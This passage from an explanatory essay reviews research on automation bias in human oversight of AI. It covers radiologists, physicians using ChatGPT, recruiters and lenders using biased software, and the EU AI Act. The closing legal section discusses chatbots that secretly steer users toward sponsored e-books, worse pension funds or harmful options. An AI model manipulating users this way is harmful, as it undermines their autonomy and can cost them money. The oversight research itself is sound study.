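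Every image came with a suggestion, so the experiment can't show how the radiologists would have done without one. Some of the gap between the two columns may come from correct suggestions helping them rather than wrong ones misleading them.

In a smaller study, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025), nine readers assessed 20 brain scans twice, once with AI and once without. On scans where the AI raised a false alarm, inexperienced readers rated them normal 63 per cent of the time without AI and 23 per cent with it. The figure fell from 60 to 47 per cent for moderately experienced readers and stayed at 63 per cent for very experienced readers. Each percentage comes from only 30 readings, but the result suggests that experience may protect doctors better than the mammography figures imply.

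Incorrect advice from humans may cause the same problem. Sánchez cites an experiment in which doctors received the same incorrect advice, attributed either to an AI system or to a human expert. The advice reduced their accuracy by a similar amount in both cases.

### Cancers that the software misses

A doctor can reject an AI's wrong suggestion, but has nothing to reject when the AI fails to mark a tumour. Sánchez describes an eye-tracking study in which ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. Of the cancers the AI missed, the typical reader found 71 per cent when working alone and 39 per cent when using the AI. The sample of readers was small, and the researchers deliberately chose a set of cases with many AI errors. Still, the drop is large and suggests that readers took the absence of a mark as a sign that the image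 was normal.

Doctors may also fail to notice that a system performs poorly overall. Hundreds of American hospitals used the Epic Sepsis Model, which warns of a life-threatening reaction to infection, before independent researchers had evaluated it. When researchers checked it against 38,455 hospital stays, they found that it had missed two-thirds of sepsis cases and that about 88 per cent of its alerts were false. Someone has to test such software across many patients, because a doctor who sees one alert at a time, and never sees the alerts that should have appeared, would struggle to notice these failures.

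The best evidence for AI in screening comes from MASAI, a Swedish trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported reading or standard reading by two radiologists. Radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 5.0 without it, and AI support cut the reading workload by 44 per cent.

MASAI also counted the cancers diagnosed between screening rounds. If radiologists had been missing many tumours because the software had not marked them, the AI group should have had more of these cancers. It had 1.55 per 1,000 women, compared with 1.76 in the other group. The difference could have arisen by chance, but there was no sign of harm. The trial did not measure deaths from breast cancer, or how many of the extra cancers detected in the AI group would never have caused harm.

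MASAI is consistent with the experiments with planted errors. Radiologists may well follow the software into some mistakes, but if it is accurate enough, they will make fewer overall. That is good for the average patient, but less reassuring for anyone counting on the radiologist to catch the software's mistakes.

### ChatGPT's advice with planted errors

When software marks a spot on an image, the radiologist can check it by looking at the spot. A chatbot's diagnosis is harder to check because, Sánchez argues, checking it takes much the same reasoning as reaching a diagnosis.

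In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025), Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and colleagues tested whether doctors would catch a chatbot's mistakes. The 44 physicians came from several medical institutions in Pakistan, and all had completed 20 hours of training on what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their answers critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations along with their usual reference sources.

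Half the physicians had access to the original recommendations. For the other half, the researchers had planted serious errors in three of the six. Three doctors then scored the answers without knowing which group each came from. They assessed the list of possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each one, and the proposed next steps.

| | Original advice | Errors in three cases |
|---|---|---|
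| Reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% |
| Correct first-choice diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% |

After statistical adjustment, the gap in the reasoning score was 14.0 percentage points, with an interval from 8.3 to 19.7. This is an average over all six cases, including three in which both groups received good advice. If the planted errors lowered scores only in the cases where they appeared, the gap in those cases was about 28 points.

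The advice was optional, but about 70 per cent of participants in both groups used it, according to NEJM Clinician. Making advice optional is therefore a weak safeguard if most people use it anyway.

The training may still have helped. Every participant had received it, so untrained doctors might have done even worse. No group worked without ChatGPT, so we can't tell from the trial whether the physicians given flawed advice would have done better with none. A chatbot that makes a serious error in half of its cases is also much worse than one a hospital would knowingly buy.

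Doctors can also fail to benefit from good advice. Sánchez describes a trial in which 50 attending and resident physicians worked through complex written cases, some with GPT-4 and some without. The typical score was 76 per cent with the model and 74 per cent without it, a difference that could easily be chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92 per cent. The researchers suggested that doctors may have prompted the model badly or dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted their first impression, but they did not test either explanation. If the doctors did dismiss correct suggestions, they showed algorithm aversion, or perhaps selective adherence, in much the same kind of task where Qazi's physicians showed automation bias.

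### A traffic light for doubtful advice

If a suggested diagnosis works like a nudge, another nudge might weaken its effect. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. They gave 72 physicians with AI training six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. The recommendations contained serious errors in three of the cases. All the physicians had access to the same recommendations, but only one of two groups got the nudge.

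The nudge had two parts. The top of the panel showed physicians how accurate ChatGPT had been on standard medical tests, as a reminder that it makes mistakes. Below that, each recommendation had a confidence rating and a coloured light.

The researchers set the colour of the light by having three language models (Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1) rate their confidence in the recommendation and averaging the ratings, according to Lahore University of Management Sciences, which registered the trial. The light was red if the average fell below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, orange if it was higher but less than 100 per cent, and green only at 100 per cent. For example, if ChatGPT's usual accuracy were 90 per cent and the three ratings were 95, 90 and 70, the average would be 85 and the light would be red.

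Physicians who got the nudge scored 7.6 percentage points higher than those who saw the recommendations alone. The interval ran from 1.4 to 13.9, so the benefit could be substantial or quite small. In the earlier trial, planted errors had lowered scores by 14 points, so the nudge might undo about half of the damage. However, the two trials used different versions of ChatGPT and are only roughly comparable.

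I hesitate to call the whole intervention a nudge. The reminder about accuracy is one, but a red light also gives the physician new evidence that the combined output of three models cast doubt on the recommendation. The trial tested both parts at once, so it can't show which helped, and it may mostly have tested the value of a second opinion.

The researchers had written the errors into the advice themselves, and other models may easily detect a mistake added to an otherwise sensible answer. But when ChatGPT makes a mistake of its own, the other models may make the same one, especially as one of the three raters was the model that had produced the advice. The light could then turn green for a wrong diagnosis and make the physician more confident in it.

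The wording of the reminder could matter too. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (2026) reports an experiment with 175 students in which one group read that an AI system was wrong 20 per cent of the time and another read that it was right 80 per cent of the time. The first group followed wrong suggestions less often. The physicians in Qazi's trial saw an accuracy figure, so an error rate might have worked better.

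### What explanations do to reliance

Developers often propose explanations as a safeguard, on the theory that a doctor who can see the reasons for an AI's diagnosis can tell when those reasons are bad. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) found in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* that how well this works depends heavily on the form of the explanation.

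Researchers gave 101 American radiologists 20 real cases, each with a short description and at least one CT or MRI image. A control group worked without AI. The other three groups each received GPT-4's advice in a different form: a single diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of the five most likely diagnoses with a short justification for each, or one diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. The researchers did not correct GPT-4's own mistakes.

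| Form of advice | GPT-4's accuracy | Radiologists' gain over no AI | Wrong diagnoses followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single diagnosis | 75% | 5.0 points | 25–31% |
| List of five | 65% | 2.5 points | 63–80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 12.2 points | 30% |

For the list, the accuracy and the share followed refer to its top diagnosis. The ranges depend on whether the explanation was correct. Only the gain from step-by-step reasoning was statistically significant.

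Radiologists who saw a list of alternative diagnoses followed wrong diagnoses more than twice as often as the other groups, even though doctors make such lists themselves to avoid settling on an answer too soon. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five options looks complete, so doctors stop looking for others. Doctors who saw step-by-step reasoning could find the point where it went wrong.

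However, the figures for wrong diagnoses come from few cases. Out of 20 cases, GPT-4 got four wrong when it gave step-by-step reasoning, five when it gave a single diagnosis, and seven when it gave a list, judged by the first diagnosis listed. The cases it got wrong differed somewhat between formats, and some of the wrong diagnoses may have been more convincing than others. Step-by-step reasoning also made GPT-4 more accurate, so the radiologists in that group received better advice. When the researchers kept only the cases where GPT-4 was right in every format or wrong in every format, step-by-step reasoning no longer had a significant advantage.

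Other research on explanations is just as mixed. Of 13 studies of doctors' performance in *Factors Influencing the Effectiveness of AI-Assisted Decision-Making in Medicine* (2025), five found that explanations helped, six found no effect and two found that they made performance worse. *How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians’ Trust* (2024) covers seven studies of medical imaging, and in four of them explanations increased trust. More trust helps only if the advice is reliable. The simulated mammography system also displayed a heatmap on the image, but radiologists still accepted its wrong categories.

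Sánchez urges caution because many explanations are approximations that software produces after the prediction, and they need not match how the system reached its answer. Better wording would not solve this problem, so a doctor who reviews an explanation may be checking a plausible story instead of the process that produced the diagnosis.

Doctors' own reports suggest that they use AI in two quite different ways. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* (2026) asked trainee radiologists why they had changed a mammogram rating after seeing the AI's output. Some said that it had pointed out something they had overlooked, and about as many said that they trusted the AI more than their own first judgement. When they became more confident without changing the rating, trust in the AI was the main reason. Pointing out what a doctor has overlooked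 is the purpose of a second reader, but a doctor who changes a rating because they trust the AI more has learned nothing more about the image.

Dratsch suggests making doctors feel accountable for their decisions, but the law may not encourage them to check recommendations carefully. Sánchez notes that a doctor could be liable for a misdiagnosis after following a wrong recommendation, or for ignoring available information after rejecting a correct one. As with the judges who followed a recommendation to share the blame, the safest choice for the doctor is not always the best one for the patient. Sánchez favours having doctors record why they accepted or rejected a recommendation, and the fact that the computer made it would not count as a reason to accept it.

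### Specialists' notes in a clinic trial

Doctors in laboratory studies judge a few written cases and meet no patients. Tao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, looked for automation bias in two busy hospitals in western China. Their trial involved 111 specialists and 2,069 patients. Before their appointment, some patients talked to a chatbot, which asked about their symptoms and wrote the specialist a report with a preliminary diagnosis and suggested tests. For the other patients, the specialist received only their age and sex.

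If specialists had been copying the chatbot, their notes on the first group of patients should have looked different from their notes on the second. The researchers trained a program to tell the two sets of notes apart, but it did little better than guessing. They also found no significant difference in any of five areas, including diagnosis, test orders and treatment plans.

This is useful evidence because it comes from real appointments and has a randomised comparison group, which the figures on how often Spanish police accept VioGén's scores lack. The specialists also had their own source of information, since they talked to the patient for about three minutes after spending about 15 seconds reading the report.

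But nobody planted errors in these reports, and the chatbot seems to have usually agreed with the specialists. In a sample of 576 cases, the two diagnoses matched in about two-thirds and disagreed in no more than 6 per cent. In the rest, the specialist had left that part of the notes blank, so among the cases the researchers could compare, more than nine in ten matched.

If the chatbot agrees with an unaided specialist on 95 of 100 diagnoses, a specialist who copied every report would change only five, and a program comparing whole sets of notes could easily miss them. The trial's results suggest that widespread changes in diagnosis are unlikely, but they can't show what specialists do in the few cases where the chatbot is wrong, which are the cases that matter for oversight.

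The specialists' answers also suggest that the chatbot had some influence on them. Of the 111, 72 said it was useful for their decisions, and 63 of those 72 named its preliminary diagnoses as one of its most valuable features. Consultations were 29 per cent shorter with the chatbot, at 3.1 minutes instead of 4.4. The chatbot may have saved time on routine questions, but the shorter consultations may also have given specialists less chance to notice something else.

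### Mistakes that outlast the advice

So far the question has been whether doctors follow wrong advice from the software while they can see it. It would be worse if they kept making the same mistake after they stopped using the software.

In *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, Vicente and Matute (2023) tested this with students and online volunteers, not doctors. As in their later work on warnings, participants sorted images by their dark and light cells, but here the images were presented as patients' tissue samples. The simulated AI always misclassified samples with 40 per cent dark cells and 60 per cent light cells.

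In the third experiment, 197 people classified 40 samples with the AI and 40 without it. About half had the AI first. The table shows how often they misclassified the type of sample that the AI got wrong, in per cent:

| | First 40 samples | Next 40 samples |
|---|---|---|
| AI first | 37 (with AI) | 33 (without AI) |
| AI second | 7 (without AI) | 37 (with AI) |

People who started with the AI kept making its mistake at almost the same rate after it was switched off. They were also more likely than the other group to put samples with equal numbers of dark and light cells in the category the AI had wrongly favoured, even though it had never classified such samples for them.

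Practice without the AI did not protect people, although Vicente and Matute had expected it to. The second group had an error rate of only 7 per cent on their own, but once the AI started making suggestions they made as many mistakes as everyone else. Noticing that the AI was fallible did not protect people either, since 81 per cent of participants said they had detected errors in its advice.

Participants had learned the rule only minutes earlier, so they may have taken the AI's consistent answers as a correction to it. A radiologist with 15 years of experience has much firmer knowledge. The experiment also lasted a single session, so it can't show whether a mistake picked up from the AI would last a week or persist after a conversation with a colleague.

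There is some evidence from practising doctors, though it concerns lost vigilance rather than copied mistakes. Sánchez describes a study of 19 experienced endoscopists at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help find adenomas, bowel growths that can become cancer. In the three months before AI was introduced, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of the colonoscopies studied. In the three months after, the rate was 22.4 per cent for colonoscopies they performed without AI.

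The doctors may have come to rely on the software to point things out. But the study had no comparison group, and the patients may have differed between the two periods. Similar software increased detection from 40.4 to 54.8 per cent in a randomised trial, so whether a hospital benefits overall depends partly on how often its doctors will have to work without it.

### Feedback between people and AI

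AI systems often learn their mistakes from people. *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024) traced a small bias from people to an AI system and back to people.

Researchers showed 50 people sets of 12 faces for half a second and asked whether the faces were on average more sad or more happy. Exactly half of the sets were sadder, but people answered "more sad" 53 per cent of the time. The researchers then trained an image-recognition program on these answers, and it answered "more sad" 65 per cent of the time.

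The program exaggerated the bias because doing so improved its predictions. In the extreme case where the answers are random except that 53 per cent of them are "sad", a program that always predicts "sad" will match 53 per cent of the answers, while one that predicts "sad" at random 53 per cent of the time will match only about 50.2 per cent. The less a program can learn from the faces, the more it improves its predictions by favouring the most common answer. When Glickman and Sharot trained the program on accurate answers with the same small bias, it did not exaggerate the bias.

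In the last step, a new group of people did the task with the program. They gave an answer, saw the program's answer and could then change theirs. When the two answers differed, they changed theirs about a third of the time. More importantly, the answers they gave before seeing the program's also shifted. They answered "more sad" 49.9 per cent of the time before using the program and 61.4 per cent of the time by the final block of trials.

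These people always decided before they saw the program's answer, which is the safeguard Agudo proposes for police and judges. Deciding first may protect a single decision, but here it did not stop people from gradually learning the program's bias. It has another drawback in medicine. Spitzer and colleagues cite research in which diagnostic suggestions helped doctors who saw them early but had little benefit once the doctors had formed a hypothesis.

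When Glickman and Sharot replaced the program with other people, the bias did not grow. It grew somewhat when participants believed the program's answers came from a person, but less than when they knew the answers came from a program. Both the program's stronger bias and people's beliefs about AI therefore seem to have contributed to the increase. Participants' judgements also improved when they worked with an accurate program.

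Reading a scan is a much better defined task than judging a crowd of faces in half a second, and doctors can sometimes find out whether they were right. A biopsy result, for instance, depends on the tissue, not on what anyone expected to see. Such results should help keep a hospital's software accurate if its developers retrain it on patients' records, but doctors usually order a biopsy only when they or the software suspect something. If both overlook a tumour, the scan may be recorded as normal, and the developers will then train the next version of the software on that error.

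## Recruiters and lenders advised by a biased system

A recruiter who accepts advice from software that favours men may never discover a mistake, because nobody sees how well the rejected women would have done the job. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act relies on human overseers to limit such harm. The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's research service, tested whether professional recruiters and lenders would limit it. They mostly disregarded the software's advice, but its bias still affected whom they chose.

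### Real applicants and two versions of the AI

*The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment with 1,411 people who worked in human resources or banking in Italy and Germany. To avoid deceiving them with invented applicants, the researchers first recruited 528 members of the public to serve as applicants. The applicants had five minutes to add up as many sets of four numbers as they could, and completed 61 on average. They also played a lending game in which a loan of 100 points grew to 300 and each applicant decided how much to repay. They repaid 108 points on average.

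The researchers then trained AI systems to predict who would do well at each task. A fair version used age, education, income and the score from a short questionnaire about motivation, which stood in for a job interview. A discriminatory version also used gender and nationality. It strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans.

In the summer of 2023, each professional made 12 choices, each between two applicants. Recruiters earned more if the person they hired had solved more sums, and lenders earned more if the borrower had repaid more. A group of 460 professionals worked without AI, 474 used the fair version and 477 used the discriminatory one. Those with an AI saw its grade for each of an applicant's characteristics and an overall grade on a five-step scale.

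The researchers told one group that their AI took gender and nationality into account, so relying on it could lead them to discriminate. They told the other group that relying on their AI would ensure they did not discriminate. Before starting, participants had to answer questions about this and about whether they had to follow the grades.

### What the professionals chose

When the AI rated one applicant two grades above the other, the widest gap in the experiment, participants chose the higher-rated applicant only about 55 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected by chance. They followed the fair and the discriminatory versions equally often, although the researchers had predicted that they would follow the fair one more. Afterwards they rated the two versions as equally fair, so the warning seems to have had little effect.

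The table compares the applicants that recruiters and lenders chose with those the AI recommended. It shows the average number of sums solved by job applicants and the average number of points repaid by loan applicants.

| | Chosen applicants | Recommended applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Hiring, no AI | 59.1 | – |
| Hiring, fair AI | 59.9 | 61.2 |
| Hiring, discriminatory AI | 59.9 | 64.8 |
| Lending, no AI | 109.1 | – |
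| Lending, fair AI | 107.2 | 114.9 |
| Lending, discriminatory AI | 109.8 | 119.8 |

Without AI, the professionals did no better than chance, and having an AI did not improve their results. They would have earned more by following its advice. But the researchers did not test the AI on a separate set of applicants, so its advantage would probably shrink with people it had not been trained on. The money at stake was also small. Recruiters with the discriminatory version lost the most by ignoring the advice, and their loss works out to about 84 cents.

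The AI did affect whom participants chose. Without it, they slightly favoured women, choosing the woman about 54 per cent of the time when a man and a woman were otherwise alike, although 51 per cent of participants had said beforehand that they preferred male applicants. The preference for women disappeared with the fair version of the AI and turned into discrimination against them with the discriminatory version, according to the team's 2024 conference paper, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*.

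The detailed results in the 2025 report support a more cautious claim. According to the report, the discriminatory AI reduced the preference for women across all participants and reversed it among male participants. The AI's grades for gender had only a marginal effect on choices. The result for nationality is firmer, since participants were less likely to choose Italians with the discriminatory AI, and its grades for nationality clearly moved their choices towards Germans.

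### How advice that people rarely follow can change the outcome

People can nearly ignore a system and still pick up its bias. Suppose recruiters see 1,000 pairs, each made up of a man and a woman, and the AI recommends the man every time. Without the AI, the recruiters would hire 540 women and 460 men. The AI changes their minds in only 90 pairs, so they hire 450 women and 550 men. Its advice has turned their preference for women into a preference for men, even though they agreed with it only 55 per cent of the time, which looks like indifference.

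To measure the AI's influence, we need to compare the 55 per cent with 46 per cent, which is how often the recruiters in this example would have chosen the same applicants without advice. The more obvious comparisons, with 50 or 100 per cent, are misleading. All 90 changes go in the same direction, whereas they would largely have cancelled out if the AI had recommended women in half of the pairs. The prejudices of individual recruiters can also cancel out when some favour men and others favour women, but a system that many employers use pushes all their recruiters the same way.

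The real AI also considered factors such as education and income, so it did not always recommend the man. If people had followed its recommendations at the same rate, the effect would have been smaller.

This arithmetic explains the fair version's effect less well. If that version recommended women half the time, and participants had adopted its advice in a tenth of pairs and otherwise chosen as before, the share of women chosen would have fallen only from 54 to 53.6 per cent. The fair version may have worked mainly by showing participants a screen that gave gender no grade, which could have reminded them not to consider gender. Chance may also explain part of the change.

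### Algorithm aversion or uncritical following

The conference paper concludes that participants showed algorithm aversion rather than automation bias, although its introduction says both problems were relevant. Summaries for the public give a different impression. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) emphasises that overseers were just as likely to follow an unfair AI as a fair one, but leaves out how seldom they followed either. The website Pulse Z went further, reporting that people "often blindly follow AI recommendations".

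The overseers did not follow the system blindly, or they would have chosen the higher-rated applicant nearly every time. EU Policy Lab's statement is accurate, but readers who don't know the 55 per cent figure will think the overseers were far more obedient than the experiment found.

Algorithm aversion fits better, because participants passed up advice that would have earned them more. But the experiment had no group that received the same advice from a human colleague, and people tend to discount advice whoever gives it. Participants also received no feedback on their choices, so they could not learn that the AI chose better than they did. Some participants given the discriminatory version may have rejected its advice on principle, but then we would expect that group to have followed the advice less often than the group given the fair version.

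Whatever their reasons, overseers who rejected advice this often without telling good from bad would do a lot of harm. Suppose an algorithm is wrong in 10 per cent of two-way choices and an overseer follows it 55 per cent of the time, whether it is right or wrong. The overseer would accept 55 per cent of the wrong outputs and override 45 per cent of the right ones, so 46 per cent of the final decisions would be wrong.

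The team also interviewed 13 of the participants. They generally saw themselves as representing their employer, and were unwilling to challenge its guidelines even if these conflicted with their own view of fairness. They wanted clearer instructions on when to override an AI, and feedback on whether their decisions had turned out well. An employer's own system might therefore have more authority than the one in the experiment, where participants were playing for their own money. But 13 volunteers are too few to show how common this attitude is.

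Officials in Catalonia follow software far more closely. Agudo and colleagues note that staff who use RisCanvi, which predicts whether prisoners will reoffend, agree with it 96.8 per cent of the time. They see its assessment first, then confirm or modify it, so it works as a default. Gaudeul's participants, by contrast, had to choose between two people and could treat the AI's grade as one more detail. The percentages aren't directly comparable, because many prisoners may be easy to assess and a coin toss would not match RisCanvi nearly so often. Still, presenting the assessment as a default could explain part of the difference.

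### Following advice that suits one's own views

Gaudeul and colleagues also conclude that participants followed the discriminatory AI more when its preferences matched their own, and overrode the fair one to favour the applicants they liked. That would be selective adherence. Their 2025 report cites Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc, who describe the same tendency in a 2023 study of public-sector decisions. It also cites research by Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen on police officers, who were more likely to follow an AI's advice if it matched their professional intuition. *Discretion in the Loop* (2025), a paper on college advising, interprets Green and Chen's laboratory experiments on risk scores as selective adherence too. Kentucky's judges, who overrode lenient recommendations more often for Black defendants, may be another example.

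The evidence from the recruiters and lenders is more mixed than the conclusion suggests. The discriminatory AI, which preferred men, had a stronger effect on male participants than on female ones, which supports the conclusion. But participants had also stated their preferences before they began, which allowed a more direct test. If people followed the AI selectively, those who already preferred men should have moved towards its advice while those who preferred women ignored it, widening the gap between the two groups. Instead, the gap was about the same whether participants had the fair AI, the discriminatory one or none at all.

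The report contradicts itself on nationality. In one passage, the discriminatory AI changed Italians' choices more than Germans', but in another it influenced Germans more. Only the second result would suggest selective adherence.

The experiment better supports the simpler claim that overseers still act on their own preferences when they are given fair software. German participants discriminated against Italian applicants just as much with the fair AI as without any AI. An employer that removes gender and nationality from a program therefore still has to check whom its recruiters hire.

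The team also tested a less obvious danger, proposed by the economist T. A. Khan, that a fair and accurate AI might help a prejudiced person discriminate more effectively. Suppose a recruiter hires a man unless the woman is better by at least two points. If an accurate AI shows that the woman scores 7 and the man 6, the recruiter hires the man. Without the AI, the recruiter might wrongly guess 8 and 5, and hire the woman. The gap between participants with different preferences stayed steady, which gave no sign that the AI had made their discrimination more precise.

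Other studies the report cites suggest that software's effect on discrimination depends on who uses it. In one, only evaluators aware of gender stereotypes relied less on a gender-biased AI. Another found that AI could help close the gender gap in recruitment, partly by correcting evaluators' beliefs and partly because women saw it as fairer and were more willing to apply.

### The power to adjust a forecast

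If overseers add mistakes of their own, an employer might consider taking away their power to override the software, but people may then be less willing to use the software. Sele and Chugunova (2024), in *Putting a human in the loop*, measured both effects in an experiment with 292 people, more than half of them students at ETH Zurich.

Participants predicted the percentile ranks of American high school students in a national maths test. They saw nine facts about each student, such as favourite subject and family socio-economic status, and chose whether to receive estimates from a statistical model or from another person. They knew that both sources were wrong by 15 to 20 percentiles on average. The researchers had selected human estimates that were almost identical to the model's. One group had to submit the estimate unchanged, while the other could adjust it first.

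| | No adjustment allowed | Adjustment allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the algorithm | 66% | 73% |
| Average error, in percentiles | 17.4 | 18.0 |
| Confidence, out of 100 | 41 | 48 |

Being able to adjust the algorithm's estimates made people more willing to use it and more confident in the result, but slightly less accurate. They changed 63 per cent of the estimates, so they were not simply approving what they saw. But they made smaller changes to estimates from the algorithm than to those from a person, which suggests some automation bias. *Putting a Human in the Loop*, the researchers' summary on Oxford Law Blogs, states that people were also less likely to adjust the algorithm's estimates, but the paper itself found no significant difference in how often they did so.

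Participants adjusted the least accurate estimates less often than the rest (60 per cent compared with 64 per cent) and by smaller amounts. Sele and Chugunova conclude that human monitors fail as an "emergency brake". That seems harsh, because participants had only the nine facts that the model had used. Its biggest errors presumably involved students who did much better or worse than those facts suggested, and participants could not have identified these students, however careful they were. A teacher who knew the students might have done better.

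The loss of accuracy could also be worth accepting if people who refuse the algorithm rely on a worse source. In this experiment, the human alternative was equally good, so greater use of the algorithm brought no benefit. Based on the figures in the table, the seven-point rise in use would make up for the loss if the alternative's average error exceeded about 24 percentiles.

### Human–AI pairs compared with either alone

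A single experiment can't show whether people generally improve software's results or make them worse. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that each measured people alone, an AI alone and the two together.

The human-software pairs did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than whichever of the two was better alone by 0.23 (interval 0.07 to 0.39). If the law requires a person to make the decision, the first comparison matters because it measures what the software adds. An organisation that could let the software decide alone needs the second comparison.

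The average hides a large difference. When people were better than the AI at a task, the pair beat both of them by 0.46 standard deviations. When the AI was better, the pair did worse than the AI by 0.54. One set of experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues describe illustrates this, with the share of correct answers in per cent:

| | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55 | 73 | 69 |
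| Classifying images of birds | 81 | 73 | 90 |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust the AI. People who can barely tell a fake review from a real one have little basis for deciding when the software is wrong. The recruiters and lenders in Gaudeul's experiment were in a similar position because they did no better than chance on their own.

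If this is right, better software could make human oversight less useful for catching errors, because overseers would outperform the software on fewer tasks. But most of these experiments measured only accuracy. An overseer might still be needed to explain a decision to the applicant or take responsibility for it, and a very accurate system can still discriminate.

Newer AI has not changed the overall pattern. In October 2026, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone reported in *AutoAnalysis* on a review of experiments with generative AI, which AI agents carry out and keep up to date. It covered 420 papers, almost none of them in the earlier review. People with AI again did better than people alone, by 0.53 standard deviations, but worse than the better of people alone or AI alone, by 0.35. The second figure is less certain because only 171 of the 1,955 results included a measurement of the AI alone.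 The agents may also have misread some studies, and the researchers checked only small samples of the agents' work by hand.

The first review found that the AI's explanations made no significant difference, whereas the second found that people gained more from AI that explained its answers. Neither result shows cause and effect, since experiments with explanations may differ from those without them in many other ways.

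In the 2024 review, pairs of people and AI did worst at choosing from a fixed set of options, as recruiters and judges do. In nearly all such experiments, the person and the AI each made the whole decision, and the person's decision was final. Only three experiments gave them separate parts of a task, too few to draw a conclusion. The 2026 review found better results where people and AI divided the work, though again this is only a correlation. In hiring, software could score a skills test while the recruiter judged the interview. The professionals interviewed by Gaudeul's team believed they could judge interviews better than an AI. The team's experiment did not test that belief, because its recruiters never met an applicant and saw only a questionnaire score.

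## European Union rules on manipulation and human oversight

The European Union's AI Act is meant to limit the influence of algorithms in two ways. Article 5 bans AI that manipulates people into harmful decisions. Article 14 relies on people to catch the mistakes of high-risk AI, such as software that ranks job applicants. This oversight depends on people often being able to resist an algorithm's influence, even though the ban in Article 5 is based on the premise that they can't always do so.

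The ban on manipulation has applied since February 2025, but it probably does not cover most of the steering that researchers have measured. The oversight rules will not apply until December 2027 at the earliest. Until then, people depend mainly on laws about data protection, online platforms and unfair selling.

### The ban on manipulative AI

To find an AI system illegal under Article 5(1)(a), a regulator has to establish that it uses a forbidden technique, distorts people's behaviour, and causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to cause it.

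The prohibition covers subliminal techniques, which work below a person's awareness, such as flashing an image too fast to notice. It also covers "purposefully manipulative or deceptive" techniques, such as using a cloned voice to impersonate a relative. The Act does not define "manipulative", but European Commission guidelines from February 2025 describe techniques aimed at influencing people in ways that undermine their autonomy. The guidelines contrast these with lawful persuasion, which is open about its aims and gives people accurate information.

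Distorting behaviour means appreciably impairing people's ability to make an informed decision, so that they make one they would not otherwise have made. The ban covers systems that have this effect as well as those designed to have it. According to the guidelines, it can cover a system that learned manipulative techniques in training even if nobody intended it to. This matters for software like the steering program in the button experiments, whose designers gave it a goal but no tactics. A company could still argue that it did nothing "purposeful". The guidelines are not binding, so the EU's Court of Justice would have to settle the point.

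Significant harm can be physical, psychological or financial. The guidelines tell regulators to consider how severe the harm is, how many people it affects, how long it lasts, whether it is reversible and how vulnerable the victims are. They do not set a minimum amount for financial harm.

Article 5(1)(b) separately bans AI that exploits people's age, disability, or social or economic situation. An example would be software that targets people in serious financial trouble with advertisements for predatory loans. A regulator still has to show distorted behaviour and significant harm, but does not have to identify a manipulative technique.

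Fines can reach €35 million or 7 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. In 2026 the EU also banned AI that generates child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent, but left the rule on manipulation unchanged. The new bans took effect on 2 December, according to the Slovenian regulator AKOS in *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*.

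### Applying the ban to a sponsored chatbot

The e-book experiment is a good test case because the persuasive chatbot changed so many people's choices. The table shows how Article 5(1)(a) would probably apply to it and to two more serious cases.

| | Forbidden technique | Distorted behaviour | Significant harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot secretly promotes an e-book | Probably | Probably | No |
| Chatbot promotes an e-book, with labels and a warning | Doubtful | Possibly | No |
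| Chatbot secretly promotes a worse pension fund | Probably | Probably | Possibly |
| Chatbot secretly promotes a harmful option to someone in distress | Probably | Probably | Quite possibly |

The e-book cases do not meet the Act's harm requirement, because a reader who ends up with a different but equally suitable novel has not suffered significant harm, whatever technique the chatbot used. The labelled chatbot's technique is also easier to defend because it disclosed its aim. Under the Act's introductory notes, ordinary advertising that complies with the law is not manipulative in itself.

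The pension case is harder. In the investment experiment, someone who paid in 100 units and chose the worse fund would end up with about 2.2 per cent less, which is roughly €4,400 on a pension of €200,000. The Act does not make clear whether a loss of that size is significant. If a bank steered 100,000 such customers into the worse fund, they would lose about €440 million in total. The Act does mention harm to a "group of persons", but a regulator would have to argue that many moderate losses add up to a significant one.

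The ban therefore probably doesn't cover everyday sponsored recommendations. Consumer law covers some of them. The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive already prohibits search results that hide paid placement, and a shop whose chatbot secretly favoured a sponsor would probably break that rule or the general one against misleading customers. But the shop could usually comply by adding a label, and in the e-book experiment labels and a warning made no clear difference. A chatbot that discloses its sponsor but still argues hard for the sponsor's product may well be legal under both laws.

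### What overseers must be able to do

Article 14 applies to high-risk AI. This includes software for choosing job applicants, assessing whether people can repay loans, estimating someone's risk of becoming a victim of crime, and helping judges apply the law. It also includes AI in many medical devices. The company that develops the system, which the Act calls the provider, must design it so that the people overseeing it can:

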